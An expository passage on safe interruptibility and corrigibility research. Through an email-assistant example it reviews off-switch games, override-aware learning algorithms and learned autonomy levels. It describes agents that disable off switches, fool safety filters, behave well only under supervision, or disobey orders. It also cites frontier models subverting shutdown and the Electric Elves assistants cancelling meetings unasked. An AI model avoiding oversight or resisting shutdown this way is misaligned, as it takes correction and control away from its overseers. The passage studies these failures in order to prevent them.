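Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to almost any way an agent's actions might differ from its choices. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They add a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the state and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The function can represent a person with a cancel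 button, a fixed safety rule or a damaged motor. It can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy in advance, because it depends on the whole policy, not just the single choice.

In the ordinary model, several learning objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt found that these objectives no longer all lead to the same policy when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose.

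| Objective | Algorithm | How it treats overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Find the policy with the highest total reward, whatever the reason for it | Evolution strategies | Responds to all of them |
| Value each action as if the best action will follow | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value each action as if the agent's own next choice will follow | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Value each action by the action that people let the agent execute next | Empirical Sarsa | Ignores an override of the current action but takes later ones into account |

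The proof for Q-learning is short. The algorithm looks for values Q that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of [max Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the executed action, R(s, a) is its reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts future rewards. The maximum is over all actions a′ the agent could take next. The function describing the overrides doesn't appear in the equation, so the solution is the same as if there were no overrides. Virtual Sarsa replaces the maximum with the agent's own next choice, which leads to the same solution. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is executed, so its equation depends on the overrides.

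Langlois and Everitt also show that the algorithms reach these solutions. Each update brings the estimates closer on average, because any error in the next state's value is multiplied by the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. As in the earlier proof, the agent must keep experiencing every action in every state.

An agent that responds to overrides can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where people are less able to intervene, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its current choice, or its whole policy, so that nobody sees a reason to intervene. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Evolution strategies allow both kinds of avoidance, but Empirical Sarsa only allows steering towards states where people are less able to intervene.

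They demonstrated the difference in a small test. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it could exploit a flaw in its reward. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw added 1. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent lost 3 points.

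Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw there without supervision. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. All 100 training runs gave these results. Langlois and Everitt say the two algorithms that kept getting caught are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

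However, an agent that ignores every difference between the actions it chooses and the actions it takes can't tell a supervisor's correction from damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking it earned a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they valued each step as if they would stay in control. They also left an off switch alone in a separate test. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The designer can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the off switch as an override, but has to know in advance which is which.

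### When the reward contains the overrides

Q-learning would not fix the assistant that books in Ana's absence. The equation leaves out the function that describes the overrides, but it includes the reward, and in that example the overrides determine the reward. R(s, a) is 0.2 for booking when she is at her desk and 0.9 when she is away. Q-learning would learn these values correctly and still book when she was away.

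Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a similar problem in a recommender system. Researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model learned from past clicks, it already reflects how people react to recommendations, and the incentive can return. Kenton and colleagues conclude that diagrams of an agent's incentives, which Langlois and Everitt also use, can mislead when the reward itself depends on how people respond. The algebra for Q-learning still holds because it doesn't rely on the diagrams, but it applies to Ana's assistant only if the reward measures whether a booking was good for her, not whether she objected to it.

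### Which option gets the credit

In a bandit problem, choices don't affect later states, so the Bellman equation reduces to an option's expected reward in the given context. We still have to decide which option to credit with the reward when the assistant chooses one and Ana makes it take another. Suppose the assistant announces each booking ten minutes before sending it, and Ana can replace it with her own version in that time.

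If the learner credits the chosen option, every reward that follows a decision to book counts towards booking. Let o be the probability that Ana overrides a booking. The estimated value of acting is:

(1 − o) × (average reward when she lets it pass) + o × (average reward when she overrides it)

The formula includes o, so the learner's estimate depends on the pattern of the user's overrides. This is why the first assistant's estimate was 0.84, and why it would fall to −0.2 if she stopped fixing its errors.

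If the learner credits the executed option, the reward for a replaced booking goes to whatever Ana did instead. The estimate for acting no longer includes o or the second average. It is just the average reward when she lets a booking pass, so an override doesn't change it. Crediting rewards this way is the one-step version of what Q-learning does.

The result overestimates the value of acting because Ana stops the bad bookings. It would be a fair estimate only if her overrides were unrelated to how good the bookings are, as with the rain at the warehouse. In the first example, only the right bookings get past her, so acting appears to be worth a perfect 1. The table shows both estimates for different levels of vigilance, when the true value of acting without her is −0.2 and asking is worth 0.8.

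| Share of errors Ana catches | Credit to the chosen option | Credit to the executed option |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0% | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At 90 percent, the learner that credits the chosen option would ask, and the one that credits the executed option would act. The second learner doesn't count the user's overrides as consequences of its choices, but they still determine which bookings it learns from. As a result, the better the user is at catching errors, the higher the learner's estimate of its own booking accuracy.

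Langlois and Everitt avoid this bias because the reward in their model depends only on the state and the executed action. The state must therefore contain anything that affects both Ana's decision to override and the quality of the booking. This condition fails if she cancels a call because she knows, and the assistant doesn't, that the client is about to leave for a rival.

If the assistant that scores silence credits the executed option, it no longer has a reason to prefer Ana's absence, but it also learns nothing from her overrides. When she cancels a booking before it goes out, the −1 isn't counted in the estimate for acting, which is +1 whether she is at her desk or not. The assistant will therefore book every call, including the 40 percent she doesn't want, however often she cancels.

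*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the same choice for cases where a safety check replaces an agent's unsafe actions. The agent can learn from the action it chose, from that action with a penalty, from the executed action, or from the last two together. Crediting the chosen action suits methods that learn only from the agent's own current choices, such as the policy gradient training that Cursor uses for Tab. A designer using such a method can't simply switch to crediting the executed action.

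In their simulations of a pendulum and a small drone, adding a penalty improved training. Their safety check is a program that examines every action, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by proposing actions that pass. This is consistent with the example of the assistant that waits for Ana to leave, because Ana isn't always watching and an assistant can lower its penalties by acting when she isn't.

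### Bandits whose advice people don't follow

Medical researchers have long had to distinguish between the treatment they assign and the treatment that a patient actually takes. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, brought this distinction to bandits, with the example of an app that recommends treatments to people who have had a stroke. They compare three rules for crediting the result:

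- "Chosen" credits the treatment that the app recommended.
- "Actual" credits the treatment that the patient took.
- "Comply" credits a treatment only if the app recommended it and the patient took it.

"Chosen" ignores what patients do with its advice, so it is an ordinary bandit and the usual guarantees on regret hold. Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, note that standard Thompson sampling also treats the chosen action as the one that takes place. The drawback is that "Actual" can learn faster if most patients ignore the app, because the results of recommending each treatment then look similar.

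But "Actual" and "Comply" can also fail permanently. Della Penna and colleagues imagine a harmful treatment that healthy, rich patients always take, while poorer and less healthy patients take it only if the app recommends it. If enough of the patients are healthy and rich, those who take the treatment do well on average because they were healthier to begin with. The learner attributes their good health to the treatment and keeps recommending it to the patients it harms. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of patients, so more data never corrects the error. Ana's assistant makes the same mistake when it judges its bookings only by the ones she let through.

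They run a learner for each rule and have another bandit learn which learner to follow. Since one of the three learners is an ordinary bandit, the combined method still has a regret guarantee. In simulations based on a real stroke trial, it saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance.

A regret guarantee doesn't settle what the learner should be trying to achieve. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) describes a recommendation as only an "intent to treat" and separates it from the treatment that follows. In *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026), the designer has to choose a target before choosing an algorithm. The target can be how well things go under the current arrangement, including people's overrides, or how well they would go if the learner had direct control. For the assistant that relies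 on repairs, the first is 0.84 and the second is −0.2. Both numbers are correct, but only the second is relevant to whether Ana can safely leave the assistant unsupervised.

Della Penna proves that the first target can be worth strictly more than anything the learner could achieve alone. Suppose two treatments are equally likely to be right, and only the doctor can tell which one a patient needs. A learner that leaves the choice to the doctor scores 1, and one that imposes either treatment scores a half. If Ana knows things about her clients that the assistant can't see, the assistant may do better by asking her, no matter how much data it collects.

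Estimating the second target from the first is also hard using the log alone. The usual statistical method assumes that the average difference between the options is the same for people who would follow a recommendation and people who wouldn't. Ana violates this assumption whenever she overrides a booking because she knows it is bad. When the data can't determine the second target precisely, Della Penna's algorithm uses a wide range of possible values instead of a precise estimate.

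### Records that would pass the second test

The assistant passes the second test of respect if overrides become rarer only when it does what Ana wants. To pass, it should log four facts separately: what it chose, what the software carried out, whether Ana overrode it, and whether she was in a position to notice. The cancel button should work whatever the learner's estimates are. A cancellation should count as evidence about whether Ana wanted that booking, but should not itself change the reward. The reward comes from the designer's values for wanted and unwanted bookings, so an unwanted booking gets the same reward whether or not she catches it.

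The assistant should treat her silence while she is away as missing information. When she gets back, it can show her a random sample of the bookings she didn't cancel. In the example, she cancels 5 of the 100 bookings it makes while she is out and says nothing about the other 95. If she reviews 19 of those 95, she should find about 7 that she didn't want, which suggests about 35 among the 95. Adding the 5 she cancelled gives 40 unwanted bookings in 100, the same rate as when she is at her desk. Acting then scores 0.2 in both situations, and the assistant asks in both. The sample has to be random because an assistant that chose which bookings to show her could learn to show her the good ones.

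For the assistant that relies on repairs, the designer should score each logged booking as it stood before Ana fixed it. This gives a score of −0.2, which the designer can keep alongside the 0.84 that Ana and the assistant achieve together. Someone has to supply the penalty of 2 for an unrepaired error, because the log contains no such errors if Ana repairs them all.

An assistant that plans several steps ahead should also value later steps by assuming it will take the best action at each one, as Q-learning does, so that it gains nothing by reaching a situation where Ana can't cancel.

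A designer can check the result by taking bookings that the assistant thought equally likely to be wanted and comparing how it handled them when Ana was in and when she was out. It may reasonably be more careful when she is out, because she can't catch its mistakes. If it is bolder, it has probably learned to avoid her overrides. It might also act because she isn't there to answer a question, but in most cases it could wait until she is back.

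All of this depends on Ana reading what she reviews, and she may click through the sample carelessly, as people do with permission prompts. Mixing in a few bookings she has already cancelled would show how carefully she is reading. If she approves half of those, the assistant should give little weight to her other approvals.

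## Why an agent might accept being overridden

The fixes in the last section change a learner's records, rewards or algorithm so that it gains nothing by avoiding overrides. Some researchers have instead looked for conditions in which an agent would expect to do best by letting the user overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model, in which a robot has an off switch that a person can press and the robot can disable. A robot with almost any goal seems to have a reason to disable the switch because, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

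### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, or switch itself off. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. The case for deferring has five premises:

- The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.
- The robot is uncertain how good the action would be for her.
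- She knows, and she allows the action only if it would do her good.
- Deferring costs nothing.
- There is only one round, and her decision is the robot's only source of further information.

Suppose a client proposes a call that, compared with doing nothing, is worth +1 to Ana with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. If the assistant books it, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers, Ana allows the call when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

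Deferring is worth this much only because Ana's decision depends on whether the call is good. If she approved 60 percent of calls at random, deferring would be worth 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12, and the assistant should switch off instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a decision worse on average.

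### How learning removes the reason to defer

Let p be the probability that Ana wants the call. Acting is worth 3p − 2 and deferring is worth p. When p is above two-thirds, acting beats switching off, and the gain from deferring instead of acting is 2(1 − p), which shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain that she wants the call. The last two columns show what happens if asking slightly reduces the payoff, or if Ana gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

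| p | Act | Defer | Defer, asking costs 0.05 | Defer, Ana errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When p is 0.99, either problem alone makes acting better than deferring. The assistant should stop deferring once p passes 0.975 if the only problem is the burden of asking, or about 0.95 if the only problem is the errors.

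A bandit can reach these levels quickly. If it starts with both counts at 1 and Ana approves 39 client invitations in a row, its estimate is 40/41, or just under 0.976. If it acts on that estimate, it will send the fortieth invitation without asking. If she approved some of the 39 without reading them, it will have stopped asking too early.

A bandit can also have reason to keep deferring after its estimates converge. If Ana wants nine in ten of a client's calls and the assistant can't tell which, its estimate will settle at 0.9. Asking will still gain 0.2 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so the assistant should keep asking however much data it has. The reason to defer disappears only if she nearly always wants the calls or the assistant learns to pick out the ones she doesn't want.

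Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × (how sharply her approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

Learning shrinks σ² and therefore the first term. The second term remains as long as the person sometimes overrules the robot by mistake. In the paper's example, a car driving a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't give the child an off switch.

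A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and deferring to the user is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. The gain from deferring is then so small that mishearing one answer in fifty would make booking the better choice. Neth adds that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse even free information, because the information could mislead it.

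### The problem of fully updated deference

AI safety researchers call the general objection the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. It may resist correction earlier if it expects to learn what it needs in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. Ana's old email is such a source for her assistant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and on where else it can get the same information.

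One reply is that losing deference does no harm if the agent has learned correctly. At 0.99, a question with a penalty of 0.05 leaves Ana 0.03 worse off on average, so she should prefer not to be asked. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, make a similar point about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be corrigible but practically useless. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

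They also show that the original result can easily fail. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot expects to do more good by staying on and proposing the other action. Adding a "wait" button fixes this, because the person can then reject one proposal without ending the game. Ana's assistant likewise needs to distinguish between having a call cancelled and being switched off.

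Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their agents fail. Agents that disobey a shutdown order typically pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. But Freedman and Gleave accept that a wrong model of the user is a serious problem. For example, an agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as the person's mistake.

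### Obeying people who make mistakes

Ana's assistant could make the same error. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that she wants a call, but she says no when it asks. If it assumes that she answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, the probability that she wants the call is still 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92 percent. Booking the call then has an expected value of 0.75, so an assistant that only maximised expected value would book it even though she had just refused.

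*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. In the paper's setup, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot uses her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then decides whether to obey. If she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of her will do better on average than one that always obeys.

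The robot obeys less as it learns what a person wants, and eventually follows an order only if that order was already the best choice. Disobeying eventually helps most with people who make many mistakes, though the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

These results depend on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did much less harm. If Ana cancels calls to keep a bid confidential but her assistant's model doesn't include confidentiality, her cancellations will look like random mistakes to the assistant.

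They propose a trial period to catch this. In one simulation, the robot obeys the first ten orders whether or not it agrees with them. For each order, it checks whether its model, given that order alone, would have chosen the same action. A sound model would nearly always pass this check, so if the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

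### Errors the agent can't see

A trial period helps only if the robot can recognise its mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot watches the person choose the good action every time, believes it has predicted her perfectly, and then chooses the bad one itself. An email assistant could make the same mistake if its log recorded saving a draft and sending an invitation as the same event. After watching Ana save forty drafts, it might start sending invitations.

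Carey also tested what happens when the agent's goal contains a programming error. In one game, a safe action earns the person 1, while a risky action earns 2 or −50 with equal probability. She knows which it will be. The agent has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54. An agent with the error always takes the risky action, so the overall chance that she loses 50 is 5 percent. This lowers the expected score by 2.5, while the most the agent could earn her is 2.

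Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey. The faulty agent is uncertain which outcome will occur, but it counts both as good, so it carries on. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can tell the agent to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't. She then earns 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

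Hard-coding also has a weakness, because an agent that plans ahead may avoid situations in which the button works. Carey tried giving the agent as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing. This worked when avoiding the button slightly reduced the agent's reward, but failed when avoiding it slightly increased the reward. The paper recommends a small shutdown module that has code people can verify and that still works if the rest of the system contains large errors. The agent should also have a slight incentive to keep the module.

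This division of labour seems right to me because checking that one button works is much easier than checking everything an assistant believes about its user.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that if people sometimes err, an agent has a reason to defer only if it represents its own uncertainty rather than just a best guess. For shutdown, they rely instead on giving the instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Current models don't always give shutdown this priority. In an experiment the paper cites, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

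### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its file-deletion code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

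| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, can make the assistant defer less.

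Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, applies this idea to repeated decisions. The human privately knows how much she values each outcome, and the AI privately knows whether its proposal is sound. In each round, the AI either plays, which means going ahead, or asks. The human chooses whether to trust the proposal or oversee it, but her choice matters only if the AI asks:

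| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposal goes ahead, after the cost of asking | The human can stop or correct it, after the costs of asking and overseeing |

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth −840 on average if the shelf is hazardous and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve the grab if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking, even though its sensors indicate that the shelf will probably spill its load.

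The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the question that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know whether she would want to stop a hazardous grab, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. At 50 percent, this arrangement averages 96 more per round than never asking.

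The operator learns something from the question because the robot rarely asks one. If it asked about every grab, she would learn nothing about the shelf from a question and would go back to expecting +49.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. Nine in ten hazardous grabs topple the stack or drop the item, which never happens when the shelf is sound, so she would probably discover the hazard after one or two such grabs. When the evidence is less clear, the number of rounds she needs is roughly the required change in her belief, in log-odds, divided by the average information in each outcome. The robot could instead start asking before she responds to its questions. Tong assumes that she ignores the first question but learns from it, so she can stop the next grab. Because the first grab still goes ahead, the chance that she would want to stop it must be somewhat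 higher for asking to be worthwhile.

Tong's model leaves out several things that matter for an email assistant. In the model, a bad grab doesn't change the next situation, and the penalty for asking stays the same however many questions the operator has answered. The robot and the operator share one goal, so the robot never has a reason to hide a hazard. The operator also has no way to stop the robot when it acts, so the model doesn't show whether an agent would obey a cancel button. Tong leaves open how best to combine asking with learning from outcomes over the long run.

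### Which decisions need a rule

For much of Ana's email, the value of information is a good enough reason for the assistant to defer to her. If it can't tell whether she wants a colleague's meeting, it should ask. Once she has wanted the last forty such meetings, it can reasonably stop asking. This approach works when the assistant's estimates are roughly right, Ana knows something it can't easily find out, she reads its questions, and she can undo its mistakes.

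The assistant needs a rule that her cancellations always take effect. Without one, it could weigh a cancellation against its own estimate and book a call she had just refused, as in the 92 percent example.

A standing instruction such as "never send an invitation without asking me" needs the same protection. If the true probability is 0.99, obeying it leaves Ana worse off by 0.03 per invitation. If the assistant estimates 0.99 but the true probability is 0.9, she is better off by 0.15 when it asks. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the assistant's estimate is this far off.

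A well-calibrated assistant would already have allowed for that chance, so its overall estimate would be at most 0.975 and it would still have no reason to stop asking. The rule protects Ana from an assistant that underestimates how often it is wrong and can't detect this from its own estimates. She may also have reasons for the instruction that the assistant's utilities leave out, such as wanting to decide for herself what goes out under her name.

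But if the assistant has to ask about every invitation, each question becomes less informative, as in the warehouse. The assistant should therefore have a separate warning that it uses only when it finds a problem, such as a rival bidder's name in a subject line.

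## Who decides when the agent may try more autonomy

If the assistant must ask about every invitation, it also can't find out by trial whether Ana would be happier with fewer questions. To do that, it has to send an invitation she hasn't approved, as Thompson sampling did with about 3 percent of client calls in the earlier example. Ana can apologise for an email sent in her name, but she can't take it back, and the client hasn't agreed to the experiment either.

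The trial can still look worthwhile if expected reward is all that counts. Suppose a client will propose 50 calls this year, and asking Ana about each one earns 0.8 points. There is a 30 percent chance that she would be glad to have them all booked without a question, which would earn 1 point per call. Otherwise, the first booking will earn −2 points and the assistant will go back to asking. The trial gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 points if she is glad and loses 2.8 if she isn't, so it gains 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.04 points on average. It would lose points on average if 32 or fewer calls were still to come, so the case for experimenting on a client is stronger when that client writes more often.

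The assistant could instead ask Ana, "May I book this client's calls without checking?" If asking subtracts 0.2 points and she answers correctly, the average gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 = 2.8 points, and nobody receives an unwanted email. But she may not know how she feels about unsupervised bookings until she has seen some. A trial can still teach them both something, but she can decide whether to run one.

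### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning method for robots and self-driving cars in which the system chooses an action together with a level of autonomy, and a person controls which levels it may choose from. The paper's main example has four levels, and the last column of the table shows how they would apply to email.

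| Level | The person's part | Possible feedback | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Does the task by hand | None | Leaves the invitation to Ana |
| 1: verified | Must approve the action before it starts | Approval or disapproval | Asks before sending |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or nothing | Announces the invitation while Ana is at her desk, and sends it unless she cancels |
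| 3: unsupervised | None | None | Sends the invitation |

The system uses past feedback to learn a *feedback profile*, its estimate of how likely each feedback signal is for a given action, situation and level of autonomy. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes the costs of the task, the level of autonomy and the person's help.

A lower level of autonomy can take less of Ana's time than the highest one. Suppose a question takes her a minute, and a refusal takes another three because she then arranges the call herself. Reading an announcement takes half a minute, but overriding it takes another six because she has to drop her work in a hurry. If she objects to a share q of the invitations, asking takes 1 + 3q minutes on average and announcing takes 0.5 + 6q. Asking takes less time whenever she objects to more than one invitation in six.

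A separate *autonomy profile* lists the levels that the system may use for each action in each situation. The planner considers only plans that stay within this list. If the list allows only levels 0 and 1 for client invitations, the assistant can't send one unsupervised, even if its feedback profile makes that look like the better option.

The system uses *gated exploration* to extend the list. Occasionally it picks a neighbouring level to try, favouring levels it expects to work better. If the level isn't on the list, the system must get a person's permission before trying it. For example, a month of approvals might prompt Ana's assistant to ask whether it could start announcing client invitations instead of asking about them, but it can't treat those approvals as permission for the change. If she agrees, the system learns from her overrides how well the new level works.

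Someone still has to write the first list of autonomy levels the agent may use. Basich and colleagues recommend a short list where mistakes would be serious and a longer one where they would be minor. A self-driving car might start with tight limits near pedestrians and looser ones on a motorway, and an email assistant could start with tighter limits for clients than for close colleagues.

### What the convergence theorem promises

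Basich and colleagues prove that a system using gated exploration will eventually settle on the cheapest level in every situation, even if it starts with poor estimates of the person's feedback. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The person responds consistently to the same situation, apart from a small error rate, and the probabilities of their responses stay fixed (an assumption that the next section examines).
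- Every combination of situation and action keeps coming up, and the system's estimates of the feedback converge.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the first list to the cheapest level, and the person would permit every level in the chain.

The proof has two steps. First, as signals accumulate, the feedback profile approaches the person's true probabilities, until one more signal would no longer change the choice of level. Second, the system always has some chance of trying a neighbouring level, so it eventually reaches the best one.

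The chain matters because the system moves one level at a time. Ana might be happy for the assistant either to ask her or to book calls without involving her, but hate watching the countdown at level 2. If she refuses level 2, an assistant that starts at level 1 will never reach level 3, even if she would like level 3 best.

The theorem's definition of what a person "would permit" is also weak, because it includes any level of autonomy the person would approve with a probability above zero. Suppose Ana firmly wants to keep approving client invitations herself, but she clicks yes by mistake on 3 percent of requests for more autonomy. If the assistant asks every week, the chance that she agrees at least once within a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or 79 percent. Asking for permission therefore protects her only if the designer limits how often the assistant can ask, and a single refusal should last.

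The method learned fairly quickly in a simulation where a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The robot started with only levels 0 and 1 at these obstacles. When it repeated one route, it needed about 275 feedback signals to choose the best level in nearly all the situations it could still meet. On the first run, it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. By the 150th, it asked for none, left 12.5 percent of actions to the person and did the rest unsupervised. When the routes varied, it needed about 375 signals to reach nearly the best levels across the whole campus.

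If Ana dealt with five relevant messages a day, 375 signals would take 15 working weeks. Collecting them would add little work, because the signals came from help that the person had to give anyway. But these tests used simulated people who followed the theorem's assumptions. A real user's responses could take longer to learn, or never become stable.

A simulated car, which had to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, learned the best level of autonomy for almost 90 percent of situations from fewer than 60 feedback signals. It eventually did the whole manoeuvre unsupervised and received no feedback from then on. An email assistant that reached this stage could not tell that Ana had changed her mind unless it showed her some of its bookings to review.

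### Competence as what the person will allow

"Competence" here means the level of autonomy that incurs the least penalty given how the person actually responds, so it measures the person and the machine together. Basich and colleagues point out that a person who underestimates a robot makes it less competent in this sense. Overestimating it is more worrying, because if Ana approves everything without reading it, her assistant can count as highly "competent" at sending invitations that embarrass her.

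In a follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that convergence does not guarantee good competence. For example, a person might let a robot open light doors but not heavy ones, which make up half of its attempts. If the robot ignores the size of doors, this feedback looks random, and it keeps relying on the person. In the follow-up, the robot looks for situations where feedback seems random, then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that explains the pattern. In simulation, this let the robot work at higher levels of autonomy and lowered its costs.

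Ana's assistant could do the same if she refused half of one client's calls. It might find that she refuses them only while a tender is open. This seems a better response to mixed signals than averaging them, but it works only if the assistant has a record of the tender.

### Electric Elves: learned autonomy in an office

Two decades before these simulations, a research group at the University of Southern California tested learned autonomy on its own members. From June to December 2000, ten people used Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that ran day and night. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the trial.

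In the first version, whenever a decision came up, Friday asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to train two decision trees (learned sequences of simple tests), one to choose what to do and the other to choose whether to leave the decision to the user.

Early tests were promising, but Friday would wait indefinitely for a user who didn't answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had it decide by itself after five minutes without a reply. Scerri and colleagues report "some dramatic failures" once the system was running full time:

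- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after generalising from a few examples and then running out of time.

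These users had told Friday which decisions it could make alone, so it had a kind of permission. But the decision tree determined which new cases were similar enough for that permission to apply, and it could be wrong. Another problem was that Friday took a user's silence as consent once the time limit passed.

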